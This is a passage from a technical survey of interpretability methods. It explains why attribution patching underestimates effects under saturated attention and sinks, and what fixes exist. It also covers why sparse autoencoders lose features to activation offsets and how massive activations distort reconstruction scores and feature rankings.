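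The derivative of the content token's weight $A$ with respect to its own score is $A(1-A) = 0.0025$. Multiplying this by the score change of 8 gives a predicted rise of 2 percentage points, but the true rise is 88 points. Attribution patching therefore makes a patch that turns the head on look almost irrelevant.

The general formula shows why this happens. If $g_k$ is the gradient of the output with respect to the attention weight on token $k$, Edin and colleagues write the gradient with respect to the score of token $j$ as

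$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial s_j} = A_j \sum_{k\neq j} A_k\,(g_j - g_k)$$

Every term in the gradient contains a product of two different attention weights. When one token has nearly all the attention, these products are all small, so the gradient with respect to every score is small, including the sink's own. Heads that use a sink as an off switch will often be in this state because, as Su and colleagues point out, softmax brings a token's weight close to zero only when the scores are extreme.

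The size of the error depends on how much the score changes. While the content token's weight is small, raising its score by $\delta$ multiplies the weight by about $e^\delta$, whereas the gradient predicts a factor of $1+\delta$. For a change of 2, the weight rises by about three times the predicted amount, but both amounts are negligible compared with the sink's weight. The error becomes serious when the change is large enough for the content token's weight to exceed the sink's.

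The accuracy of the estimate also depends on which run the analyst starts from. Lowering the content token's score from 8 to 0 reduces its attention by 88 points, and the gradient at 8 predicts a fall of 84. But reversing the prompts does not always fix the problem. If the scores were 0 and 12 instead, attention would be saturated at both ends, and the gradient would predict a change of 3 points in either direction, when the true change is 99.5.

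When attention is saturated, attribution patching is most prone to error for queries and keys, because they feed directly into the softmax. It is less prone to error for value vectors, because a head's output is linear in them once its attention is fixed. It also can't miss an effect at a first token that both prompts share, because exact patching has no effect there.

### Repairs at the softmax

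The most direct fix is to stop approximating the softmax. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) studied Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, treating each head's query, key, value and output at each position as a separate component. They ranked the components by exact effect and by estimated effect on a pair of prompts about which countries Barcelona and Beijing are in. In Pythia-12B, many components with large exact effects had low estimates. These were mainly queries and keys, and patching many of them changed the attention weights considerably.

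Their method, AtP\*, recomputes the attention weights $A'$ with the patched query or key and uses a gradient only from there on:

$$\hat\Delta = \sum_k (A'_k - A_k)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial A_k}$$

In the sink example, this gives the correct 88-point change in attention. Doing it for all queries and keys together takes less compute than two forward passes. Everything after the attention weights is still estimated linearly.

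AtP\* also addresses an unrelated cause of underestimates. A component can affect the output directly and through later layers, and the two effects can nearly cancel. A small error in either can then make the estimated total far too small. Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the absolute estimates. For attention components in the Barcelona example, most of the improvement came from recomputing the softmax.

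GIM, a method from Edin and colleagues, still uses gradients, but it computes the softmax gradient as if the scores were divided by a temperature of 2, which spreads attention more evenly. In the sink example, the content token's weight becomes 4.7%, and the predicted rise is 36 points (18 if the implementation also divides the gradient by the temperature). That is enough to make the query a candidate, but it is a poor estimate of the effect.

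GIM was designed for a different problem, which Edin and colleagues call attention self-repair. Suppose two tokens with identical value vectors each get half the attention. Suppressing either one changes nothing, because softmax moves its attention to the other, but suppressing both can change the output a lot. Exact patching of a single score correctly gives zero effect here, while GIM is designed to give a nonzero one. In the sink example, exact patching gives a large effect that the gradient misses. Edin and colleagues found 65 to 1,200 cases of self-repair per input on average, depending on the model and dataset. But they counted a case only if at least two tokens each had more than 1% of the attention. The content token in the sink example would not meet that threshold, so the counts don't measure how often sinks hide effects.

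Edin and colleagues tested GIM on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which scores how well the selected connections recover a model's behaviour. Across four models with up to 8 billion parameters, GIM averaged 2.13, against 0.93 for attribution patching and 1.56 for the best version of integrated gradients. The softmax rule probably contributed little to this improvement. GIM also treats normalisation denominators as constants and halves gradients where two inputs multiply, as in the $20X^2$ example. They removed one part at a time in a related test, which scores how well a method finds the input tokens that matter. For Gemma-2-2B on yes-or-no questions, the score fell from 0.59 to 0.53 without the softmax rule, to 0.37 without the constant denominators and to 0.09 without the halving.

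GIM can estimate the effect of a single component less accurately than uncorrected attribution patching. Zhang and Wang found that its error on the five most important heads in each task was significantly higher than attribution patching's on 12 of 13 tasks. Across all heads in Pythia-410M, however, GIM reduced the error from 4.4% to 2.6%. It may improve the estimates for typical heads but worsen them for the most important ones.

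### Following the curve between the two runs

Integrated gradients replaces the gradient at one end with the average gradient over points between $a$ and $a'$. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives an example of why this helps. The function $1-e^{-5x}$ rises by 0.993 between $x=0$ and $x=1$, but its gradient at 1 is only 0.034. Averaging the gradient over the interval recovers the full rise.

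The paper warns that results still depend on the baseline and the path. This is less of a concern when patching a single component, because the two runs fix both endpoints and every smooth path between them gives the same total. The path matters when all components change at once. Changing them together takes little compute, since one set of gradients covers the whole model, but it mixes each component's effect with its interactions with other components.

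Zhang and Wang instead add the second-order term. They use a second backward pass to compute the Hessian-vector product $H\delta$ without building the full Hessian, then multiply it by $\delta$ to get the term. For large patches, they split the change into $K$ steps and apply the correction at each one, which shrinks the bound on the remainder by a factor of $K^2$.

The table applies each repair to the sink example, taking the attention on the content token as the output.

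| Method | Predicted rise in attention |
|---|---|
| Gradient at the starting point | 2.0 points |
| Gradient plus second-order term | 9.8 points |
| Softmax gradient at temperature 2 | 36.1 points |
| Five second-order steps | 92.0 points |
| Average of ten gradients along the path | 88.1 points |
| Recomputed softmax | 87.8 points |
| True value | 87.8 points |

A single second-order correction still misses most of the effect, because the curve bends upwards far from the starting point. Yet it contains a useful warning. Zhang and Wang define a reliability score as the size of the second-order term divided by the size of the first-order estimate,

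$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^\top H\delta|}{2\,|\nabla m\cdot\delta|}$$

and suggest flagging components with a score above about 0.3. Here the score is 4, so the head would be flagged. The score has a blind spot where the slope is steepest. If the two tokens start with equal scores, the second derivative is zero and so is $\tilde R$, even though the gradient predicts a rise of 200 points and the true rise is 50. That error is an overestimate, however, so an exact patch of the largest estimates would catch it.

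In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of all components, including 89% of those whose estimates were off by more than half. Only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large.

Zhang and Wang tested the corrections on head outputs. In one task, a sentence names two people and describes one giving something to the other, and the model has to supply the recipient's name. In another, the model has to supply facts. The table gives the average error for the five heads with the largest exact effects, as a percentage of the range of exact effects.

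| Model and task | Attribution patching | One second-order step | Five steps | Integrated gradients (10 points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, names | 14.8% | 5.7% | 2.9% | 3.2% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | – |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% | – |

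On the names task, five steps remove most of the error in three of the four models. In Pythia-410M, the patches are so large that one step overshoots and doubles the error. Such errors could cause a circuit to omit an important head. In GPT-2, head 11 in layer 4, which detects repeated words, has the seventh-largest exact effect, but attribution patching underestimates that effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranks the head 27th. One second-order step moves it up to 12th, and its reliability score of 1.32 would have flagged the error.

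With enough points along the path, integrated gradients and the multi-step correction should both converge to the exact effect. On facts in Gemma-2-2B, they agree with each other to within 0.1 points but remain about 41% away from the exact value. Curvature probably can't explain this gap. The path they integrate along may not quite match the reference patch.

### When exact patching is cheaper

Integrated gradients with ten points takes ten forward and ten backward passes per head, while patching a head exactly takes one forward pass. The table has no integrated gradients entry for Llama-3.1-8B because Zhang and Wang estimate that it would need about 25 GPU-days per task. But they had exact effects for that model, which they needed to score the other methods.

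The cost of the second-order correction depends on what it has to measure. A single Hessian-vector product can cover all components at once, but the result for component $i$ is then

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta_i^\top \sum_j H_{ij}\,\delta_j$$

which includes its interactions with every other component. Isolating the effect of one component requires a separate product. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, compared the combined size of these interactions with each head's own curvature in Qwen3-8B. The median ratio was 5.8 with 32 heads and 77 with all 1,152, so in a full model the interactions can swamp the term that the analyst wants.

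They also timed the methods on Gemma-2-9B, which has 14,336 MLP neurons per layer. In the table, error is the total absolute error divided by the total absolute effect on the names task. The methods that correct or verify individual estimates did so for 256 neurons, or about as many as they could process in the time the learned correction took.

| Method | Error | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|
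| Attribution patching | 1.47% | 0.3 |
| Exact patching of the largest estimates | 1.29% | 2.6 |
| AtP\*, then exact patching of its largest estimates | 1.29% | 3.5 |
| One second-order step | 1.32% | 18.7 |
| Five second-order steps | 1.31% | 169.2 |
| Integrated gradients (8 points) | 1.31% | 147.1 |
| Learned correction | 0.95% | 2.7 |
| Exact patching of every neuron | 0 | 125.2 |

Five second-order steps on 256 neurons took longer than exactly patching all 14,336. In a separate measurement on Qwen3-8B, one Hessian-vector product took as long as about 15 exact patches. Batching explains part of that gap, because the exact patches ran 16 at a time and the products ran one by one. Even so, there seems to be little reason to choose either derivative method over exact patches for isolated effects.

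The learned correction relies on errors that many components share. On a single prompt, most errors tend to have the same sign. Zhang and colleagues therefore patch 64 neurons exactly, drawn evenly from small and large estimates, and take the median error. They use the other 192 exact patches on the neurons with the largest estimates and shift the remaining estimates by that median. Compared with patching only the neurons with the largest estimates for the same amount of time, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26% in Gemma-2-9B, 11% to 24% in Qwen3-14B and 14% to 18% in Qwen3-32B. The sample has to be representative, since taking the median from the largest estimates instead increased the error in eight of nine settings.

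A shared shift improves most estimates, but it can't identify an individual head whose effect is hidden by a sink. That head has a small estimate, so it is unlikely to be among the exact patches, and its error is far from the median. The correction also made little difference to finding the ten largest effects, which both approaches recovered almost perfectly.

Errors can also recur across prompts. Zhang and colleagues learned each head's average error from earlier prompts and used it to cut the error in average effects on factual questions by 75% to 79% in Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. But on the names task, the same method increased the error in Qwen2.5-7B by 52%. They had measured heads mainly on prompts where the estimates were large, and the errors there were probably not typical.

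### Normalisation as a suspect

Normalisation is an obvious place to look for errors in attribution patching because a massive activation can make its gradient misleading. In the earlier example of a vector with one coordinate of 2,600 and 4,095 of 0.2, setting the large coordinate to zero raises each small output of RMSNorm from 0.005 to 1, a 200-fold increase. The gradient-based estimate is only a doubling, to 0.01. When the large coordinate dominates the vector's length, the derivative with respect to it is nearly zero, as in a saturated softmax.

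This matters if an analyst zeroes a massive activation, or if only one of the two prompts has a massive activation at the patched position. Researchers have often expected normalisation to cause major errors in other patches too, because any patch can change a vector's length.

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* by removing normalisation from GPT-2. They replaced the division in each LayerNorm with division by a fixed number, one layer at a time, and fine-tuned the model after each replacement. The resulting models predicted text almost as well as the originals. They then compared attribution patching estimates with the results of exact patches to the residual stream in GPT-2 Small, using 480 prompts from the names task. The control was a copy fine-tuned with normalisation in place.

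Attribution patching did not improve. The average change in error across layers was −0.026 (standard deviation 0.082), where a positive number would have meant an improvement. But the error of direct logit attribution, which estimates what a component adds directly to the output without passing through later layers, fell from 49% to zero.

So the errors can occur without normalisation, at least in GPT-2 Small on this task. Normalisation could still contribute to them in the original model, because fine-tuning may have replaced its nonlinearity with another. Edin and colleagues got an improvement from constant denominators, but this doesn't contradict the result, since they scored groups of inputs in newer models rather than single patches.

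For MLP neurons, Zhang and Wang compared the curvature of the model's output with the curvature of the neuron's own activation function. The output's curvature was 2 to 66 times larger, and the two were almost uncorrelated ($r = 0.04$). Correcting estimates with the neuron's own curvature produced errors above 750%, so most of the error must come from the network after the patched component.

This doesn't rule out the softmax as a source of error. In their experiments on heads, Zhang and Wang patched each head's output, which comes after its own softmax, so they didn't test the saturated queries and keys that Kramár and colleagues found. The downstream network also includes the softmax of every later head, and many of those heads have sinks, so saturated attention could account for part of the downstream curvature that Zhang and Wang measured.

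### Whether sinks cause the errors

None of these studies isolates sinks or massive activations as the cause of errors in attribution patching. The link is derived from the formulas for softmax and RMSNorm. Kramár and colleagues come closest to showing it for sinks. They found that many of the queries and keys that attribution patching missed change attention considerably, and all their prompts began with a BOS token. But they didn't report whether that attention had been on the BOS token or on an ordinary word.

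Baroni and colleagues report the closest result for massive activations. In GPT-2 Medium without normalisation, the length of the first token's vector peaked at about 500 instead of 3,600, while the share of heads with a sink fell only from 55% to 45%. They measured patching errors in a different, smaller model. If that model changed in the same way, its errors persisted even though the first token's vector lost most of its excess length. That would be evidence against massive activations as the main cause of the errors, but sinks would remain a possible cause.

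GPT-2 Small would be a good model for a direct test, because Ran-Milo and colleagues have already found ways to weaken its attention sink. The experiment would patch queries at later positions and record the exact effect of each patch, the attribution patching estimate and the estimate with a recomputed softmax. It would then repeat this after swapping the MLP-processed signals of the first two positions, which cuts attention to the first token from 56% to 3.5%. The control would be to swap the raw embeddings instead, which barely changes that attention. If sinks cause the underestimates, they should shrink after the first swap and stay the same after the control swap.

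The first swap also changes the model's behaviour, so the test needs a comparison within the unaltered model. It would compare heads that put, say, 95% of their attention on the first token with heads that put 95% on an ordinary word. If the underestimates were equally large in both groups for patches of the same size, the cause would be saturation in general, and sinks would matter only because they are its most common source. To test massive activations separately, the experiment could hold the normalisation denominators at the affected tokens constant in both the exact runs and the estimates.

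Models without softmax would be a poor control, even if they form no sinks. In *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, a one-layer model with ReLU attention learned the same task about as well as a softmax model and formed no sink. But ReLU has a gradient of exactly zero for every negative score, so attribution patching could miss even more in a ReLU model.

### Screening, flagging and verifying

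Whether an analyst needs estimates depends on the number of components. At the speed Zhang and colleagues measured, exactly patching all 1,152 heads of Qwen3-8B takes about ten seconds per prompt. Patching every head's query separately at each of 50 positions would take over eight minutes. Neurons are too numerous to patch one by one, since Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron activations in a 70-billion-parameter model on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. When patching everything exactly is too slow, the following procedure protects against the errors described above.

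1. Screen with attribution patching, but recompute the softmax for queries and keys. Patch neurons after their activation function and avoid whole residual vectors. In Pythia-410M, the median error was 4% for head outputs and for neurons after the activation function, 35% for neurons before it and 45% for residual vectors. With only one pair of prompts, add the backward passes that block one layer at a time, because cancellation varies between prompts and averaging over many pairs reduces it.

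2. Flag the largest estimates, and also any query or key whose patch moves a large share of attention, for example more than 10 points, even if its estimate is small. The recomputed softmax already provides this number. Flag positions where the length of the residual vector differs greatly between the two runs, since a massive activation may be present in only one of them. The reliability score can add further candidates, but only if its cost is below that of patching them exactly.

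3. Patch everything flagged, and then a random sample of what remains. The median error in the sample shows whether to shift the other estimates. The sample is weak evidence against rare misses, though. If 64 randomly chosen components contain no serious underestimate, up to 5% of the rest could still have one (at 95% confidence), which would be about 700 neurons in a layer of Gemma-2-9B.

Kramár and colleagues offer a stronger check for the last step. They patch many random subsets of the remaining components and compare the average effects of subsets with and without a given component. A statistical test then gives an upper limit on any effect that the screening could have missed. The limit assumes that effects roughly add up, which is doubtful when several queries and keys compete with the same sink. Patching the queries and keys exactly is safer in heads with strong sinks.

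## Training sparse autoencoders on activations with a constant offset

Heads and neurons are already part of the model, but an analyst has to train a sparse autoencoder to get features. On some models, most of these features never activate on any input, which is called feature death. If 70% of an autoencoder's 8,192 features are dead, it can represent at most about 2,500 concepts separately. The remaining features may then each mix several concepts, which is the problem the autoencoder was meant to solve.

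*On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) traces much of this feature death to constant offsets. Almost no features died in autoencoders trained on GPT-2, while 72% died in those trained on AlphaFold3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. Within ESM3, a language model for proteins, the share ranged from over 80% in early layers to under 20% in later ones. The training settings were the same throughout, so the differences had to come from the activations.

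### A constant part and a varying part

These autoencoders subtract a learned bias $b$ from each activation before encoding it and add $b$ back after decoding. At the start of training the biases are zero, so the input to feature $i$, with encoder row $w_i$, is

$$z_i = w_i\cdot x = w_i\cdot\mu + w_i\cdot(x-\mu)$$

where $\mu$ is the average activation. The first term, the shift, is the same for every token. The second, the signal, depends on the token.

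Suppose one of 4,096 coordinates is always 1,000 and the others vary independently around zero with a standard deviation of 1. An encoder row has length 1, so the other coordinates' combined contribution to a feature's input also has a standard deviation of about 1. A weight of +0.01 on the large coordinate adds 10 to the input, making it positive on practically every token, while a weight of −0.01 subtracts 10, making it practically never positive. Only a feature with a weight very close to zero on that coordinate can respond to what the text contains. The typical weight has a magnitude of about 0.016, so before training begins, most features are already stuck being active on practically every token or on practically none.

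Simon and colleagues measure the severity of the offset by

$$\gamma = \frac{\lVert\mu\rVert}{\lVert\sigma\rVert}$$

where $\sigma$ is the vector of the coordinates' standard deviations. In the example, $\gamma$ is $1000/\sqrt{4095}$, or 15.6. Only the length of $\mu$ matters, so ten coordinates with averages of 316 would be as harmful as one with an average of 1,000.

An analyst should rescale every token's vector to the same length before computing $\gamma$, because a few very long vectors inflate $\sigma$ and hide the offset. Rescaling multiplies each vector by a positive number, so it doesn't change which features have the largest inputs at that token. In the vision model DINOv3-7B, layers with a higher $\gamma$ appeared to have fewer dead features (a rank correlation of −0.61) until Simon and colleagues made this correction.

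### The share of features dead at the start

Encoder rows start as random directions, so the shifts of different features follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\lVert\mu\rVert/\sqrt d$. The signals have a standard deviation of about $\lVert\sigma\rVert/\sqrt d$. The typical shift is therefore $\gamma$ times the typical signal, regardless of the number of coordinates.

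Over $N$ tokens, a feature's largest signal is about $C = \Phi^{-1}(1-1/N)$ standard deviations, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For 100,000 tokens, $C$ is 4.26. A feature with a shift below $-C$ signal standard deviations never has a positive input, so the share of these features is

$$P(\text{dead by ReLU}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right)$$

In a TopK autoencoder, a feature's input must also be among the $k$ largest of all $n$ features on at least one token. When $\gamma$ is large, the shifts are so far apart that nearly the same $k$ features win every time. The bar is then roughly the shift that only $k$ of the $n$ features exceed, which lies $t_k = \Phi^{-1}(1-k/n)$ standard deviations above the average shift. This gives

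$$P(\text{dead by TopK}) \approx \Phi\!\left(t_k - \frac{C}{\gamma}\right)$$

This share includes the features that are dead under ReLU, since a feature that is never positive can't be among the top $k$ either. With $k = 64$ and $n = 8192$, $t_k$ is 2.42.

| $\gamma$ | Dead by ReLU | Dead by TopK | Features that ever fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | 3% | about 7,900 |
| 5 | 20% | 94% | about 480 |
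| 15 | 39% | 98% | about 135 |

The TopK formula is accurate only above $\gamma \approx 3$, so the 3% in the first row is approximate. As $\gamma$ grows further, the ReLU share approaches 50%, because half of all random directions point away from the mean. The TopK share approaches 99.2%, which leaves 64 features that fire on every token. These features would be hubs in any feature graph, even though they reflect only the offset.

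### Testing the prediction

Simon and colleagues first varied the offset in synthetic data, holding everything else fixed. The share of dead features rose steadily with $\gamma$ and followed the ReLU formula closely. When they kept the offset fixed and changed the spread of the data, the shares lay on the same curves, so the share depends on the ratio of offset to spread.

The rank correlation between $\gamma$ and the share of dead features in untrained autoencoders was 0.82 for death by ReLU and 0.89 for death by TopK. These results cover 454 layers from 19 models of language, images, proteins and DNA. The formulas have no parameters fitted to these data, which makes the agreement more convincing, although layers of the same model are not independent tests.

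The main errors came from assuming that signals are normally distributed. At layer 29 of ESM3, the largest signal in 100,000 tokens was typically 8 standard deviations, almost twice the value expected under a normal distribution. Signals this large can activate features that would otherwise be dead because of strongly negative shifts. In the affected layers of ESM3 and a related protein model, 5% to 15% fewer features were dead by ReLU than the formula predicts.

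### Why revival methods fail at high gamma

Training should eventually repair the damage, because the bias can learn $\mu$ and remove the shift. Simon and colleagues tracked training on synthetic data with $\gamma = 20$ and found that most of the features TopK had excluded revived within 200,000 steps. The features TopK had selected first learned to reconstruct the mean and then became less active, which lowered the activation other features needed to be selected. This happened even when the bias was frozen.

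Features with permanently negative inputs recovered far more slowly, and never recovered when the bias was frozen. Such a feature outputs zero on every token, so its weights receive no gradient, and only a change in the bias can make its input positive. The bias learns slowly because gradients on encoder weights, unlike the gradient on the bias, grow with the size of the offset. The live features therefore learn the mean first, leaving little error to move the bias. With every feature frozen, the bias reached 99% of the mean in about 120,000 steps, but in normal training it had reached only 87% after a million. At a $\gamma$ of 30 or more, 75% to 90% of features were still dead after two million steps.

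The standard method for reviving dead features is AuxK, which *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) introduced for language models. It adds a loss term that trains dead features to reconstruct the error left by the live ones. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of features died without countermeasures. With AuxK and an encoder initialized as the transpose of the decoder, only 7% were dead in a dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4.

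AuxK can't revive features that an offset has pushed below zero, because it also applies ReLU to dead features, which leaves these with no gradient. According to Simon and colleagues, it mainly prevents new deaths. As the winning features become less active, AuxK keeps alive some borderline features that would otherwise drop below zero. This helps a lot at a $\gamma$ of 10 to 20. At 30 or more, most of the negative features are dead from the start, so AuxK has far fewer deaths to prevent.

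$\gamma$ predicts how many features start out dead, but not how quickly they recover. AlphaFold3 and layer 9 of ESM3 both have a $\gamma$ of about 15 and started with about 98% of features dead. But the mean activation has a length of about 80,000 in AlphaFold3 and 500 in ESM3, so the bias has to move much further in AlphaFold3. After the same amount of training, the share of dead features had fallen to 83% in ESM3 but had not fallen in AlphaFold3.

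### Subtracting the mean

The simplest fix is to start the bias at $\mu$ instead of zero. This mean-centring removes the shift from every feature before training and adds no computation when the autoencoder runs. It reduced the share of features dead at the start from 83% to almost none on ESM3, and from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3. At layer 24 of ESM3, about 75% of features were dead after ordinary training and 25% with AuxK, but almost none with mean-centring. It made little difference for models with a low $\gamma$, such as GPT-2 and Pythia.

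The extra live features were also useful. Simon and colleagues counted how many of 187 known biological concepts at least one feature could reliably identify. A centred dictionary of 2,048 features captured 100 concepts, while an uncentred one four times as large captured 73.

Massive activations can make this fix fail by distorting the average. In the earlier example, with four ordinary tokens around zero and one at $(100,0)$, the average is $(20,0)$. Subtracting it moves the ordinary tokens to around $(-20,0)$, which gives them an offset they didn't have. The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the tokens, is at $(0.58,0)$, much closer to the ordinary tokens.

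The geometric median is a safer default than the average for centring activations. The two were almost the same in 15 of the 19 models, but differed more in two vision models and two versions of ModernBERT, a BERT-type language model. In the worst layer of the smaller ModernBERT, 55% of features were dead at the start without centring, 89% after subtracting the average and none after subtracting the geometric median.

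### When centring is not enough

Mean-centring left many features dead in Evo1, a model of DNA sequences. At the model's middle layer, it reduced the share of features dead at the start of training only from 96% to 73%, and 58% were still dead after training. Four of the 4,096 principal components hold 99% of the variance at that layer. Features aligned with those four directions have by far the most variable inputs, and TopK selects them on every token even after mean-centring removes the offset.

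PCA whitening removes this imbalance. If $E$ holds the principal directions and $D$ is the diagonal matrix of their variances, the autoencoder receives

$$\tilde x = D^{-1/2}E^\top(x-\mu)$$

so every direction has a variance of 1. Whitening left no dead features at the start in any of the 19 models. In Evo1, a partial version was enough. When Simon and colleagues raised each variance to the power $1-\alpha$, dead features disappeared at an $\alpha$ of about 0.6, well short of full whitening at 1. Dividing each original coordinate by its standard deviation was not enough, because it leaves the correlations between coordinates in place. It reduced the share only to 49%.

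The first layers of DINOv3-7B, ESM3 and two other protein models had a milder form of the problem, with 21% to 26% of features dead after centring. Simon and colleagues recommend whitening when the effective rank, a measure of how many directions the variance is spread across, is below about 2% of the number of coordinates. But three models in their table have an effective rank below that threshold and at most 2.3% of features dead after centring alone. A low effective rank is therefore a good reason to count dead features, but it doesn't prove that whitening is necessary.

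A drawback of whitening is that it makes the autoencoder use capacity on directions with little variance. Sarawatula and Klindt (2025) tested whitening on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*. With TopK autoencoders, whitening lowered the share of variance explained from 84% to 79% but raised the accuracy of the best single feature at identifying a labelled concept from 75% to 81%.

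Centring also helps other types of sparse autoencoder, but their number of dead features can be misleading. JumpReLU autoencoders, which give each feature its own threshold, had no dead features on Evo1 and AlphaFold3 after centring. But more than 640 features were active at once instead of the intended 64, so the dictionary was no longer sparse.

### What this means for language models

The worst cases of feature death from an offset are in models of proteins, DNA and images. Simon and colleagues could train autoencoders without dead features on every language model they tried, but these models (GPT-2, Pythia and ModernBERT) were all small. The result may not hold for models with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters.

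Larger language models have something similar to a constant offset. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, found coordinates with large values at most tokens in Qwen3-235B-A22B, Qwen3-Next, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-OSS. But they averaged absolute values, so their plots don't show whether a coordinate keeps the same sign, and they did not measure $\gamma$. The learned scales of RMSNorm can be very small for these coordinates, for example 0.006 where the average is 1. The coordinates therefore contribute little directly to the next block's input, but a sparse autoencoder trained on the raw residual stream receives them at full size.

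A constant offset can occur without massive activations. In Qwen3-Next, coordinate 1572 is consistently large, but no value in the residual stream exceeds 38.5. A constant offset and a massive activation can also occur in the same coordinate. In Qwen3-235B-A22B, coordinate 1423 is above 1,000 at the first token and unusually large at most other tokens.

A massive activation on its own barely raises $\gamma$. In the earlier example of one token in 128 with a value of 2,600, the PC1 share was 99.7% but $\gamma$ was only 0.09, because the token raises the average by about 20 and the standard deviation by about 230. Mean-centring does not fix the problem of massive activations. Delisle and Tan subtracted the mean before training, and the first principal component still dominated.

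Sparse autoencoders trained on language models can also lose most of their features for reasons unrelated to an offset. In *Size Doesn't Matter*, Naihin and Stambler (2026) started the bias at the geometric median, but without an auxiliary loss, 61% to 83% of features still died on Qwen3-8B and 54% to 69% on Gemma-2-2B. With the loss, almost none did. Selecting features mainly by direction, with much less weight on the length of the token's vector, reduced dead features on Gemma-2-2B to 0.1% or less even without the auxiliary loss, so long vectors may have caused most of the deaths there. But the same change left 72% of features dead at layer 18 of Qwen3-8B.

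Attention layer outputs are another difficult case, because they vary in fewer directions than the residual stream. In *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) trained a dictionary of a million features on these outputs in Llama-3.1-8B, and 87% of the features were dead. They reduced this to below 1% by starting the features in the directions with the most variance and using an optimiser that updates only active features.

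An analyst can tell these causes apart by running an untrained autoencoder on about 100,000 tokens. If many features are dead and $\gamma$ is high, the bias should start at the geometric median. If many are still dead after that, the variance probably lies in too few directions. If almost all are alive at the start but die later, the learning rate or the sparsity penalty is a more likely cause. In one centred autoencoder for an image generator, a strong penalty killed about 80% of features during training, though none were dead at the start.

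## Checking a sparse autoencoder's fit and ranking its features

Once a sparse autoencoder has few dead features, analysts usually measure how well it reconstructs the activations by the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), and rank its features' importance to the model by the rise in prediction loss when each is set to zero. Delisle and Tan show that both measures can mislead when massive activations put most of the variance along the first principal component (PC1). Their autoencoders for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance but missed 33% of the variance outside PC1. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 features they ranked most important had no counterpart in a second autoencoder trained on the same data.

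They trained TopK autoencoders with 64 active features per token on the middle layers of ten models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. The training data were 5 million tokens of Wikipedia text in passages of at most 128 tokens. For most models, they did five training runs, each with a different random seed, which sets the autoencoder's starting weights and the order of the data.

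A feature counts as shared if its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with that of a feature in the other run. Delisle and Tan also measured each feature's alignment with the PC1 direction $v_1$ as $a_j = \cos^2(d_j, v_1)$, where $d_j$ is the feature's direction.

### How PC1 hides reconstruction error

Any activation splits into a part along PC1 and a part perpendicular to it, so the squared errors in the two parts add up. If $w_1$ is the PC1 share, then

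$$\text{FVU} = w_1\,\text{FVU}_{\text{PC1}} + (1-w_1)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{rest}}$$

where each term on the right is the error in one part divided by the variance of that part. The autoencoders reconstruct PC1 almost perfectly, with less than 0.3% of their total error lying along it. Dropping the first term gives

$$\frac{\text{FVU}_{\text{rest}}}{\text{FVU}} \approx \frac{1}{1-w_1}$$

GPT-2 has a PC1 share of 0.970 in the training data, so the usual score should understate the error outside PC1 by a factor of about 33. On held-out text the share was 0.9685, so the expected factor was 31.7. The measured error was 0.44% in total and 14.1% outside PC1, which is also a ratio of 31.7. Qwen-2.5-7B has a PC1 share of 0.9989, which makes the factor about 890.

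An autoencoder that reproduced only PC1 would explain 97% of the variance in GPT-2 and 99.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B. A high score is therefore weak evidence of a good fit on these models. The score is still useful for ranking two autoencoders trained on the same activations, because PC1 shrinks both their errors by the same factor.

Comparisons between models are less reliable. Of the nine models with held-out results, Qwen-2.5-7B has the lowest total error and Gemma-2-9B the highest (6.7%). But Qwen-2.5-7B has the highest error outside PC1, where Gemma-2-9B's is 22%. The two errors also moved in opposite directions when Delisle and Tan evaluated a public autoencoder for Pythia-160M on chunks of 2,049 tokens instead of 128. Total error rose from 2.4% to 11.9%, while error outside PC1 fell slightly, from 19.4% to 17.8%.

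The autoencoders do learn something outside PC1. In GPT-2, the autoencoder leaves 14% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained, while keeping each token's 64 largest principal components outside PC1 leaves 36% unexplained. But even a corrected score can't show that the features are the right ones. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested four leading designs on synthetic data with known features, and three of them explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features.

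### The most important features recur least

Some disagreement between training runs is normal. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that only 30% of the features in a large dictionary for Llama 3 8B appeared in runs with other seeds. The features that matter most to the model should still recur more often than the rest, since the data should constrain their directions more tightly.

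Delisle and Tan found the reverse among the top-ranked features. In GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and the three larger Pythia models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 features had no match in another run. Among 50 features chosen at random, only 19 to 27 would have had no match.

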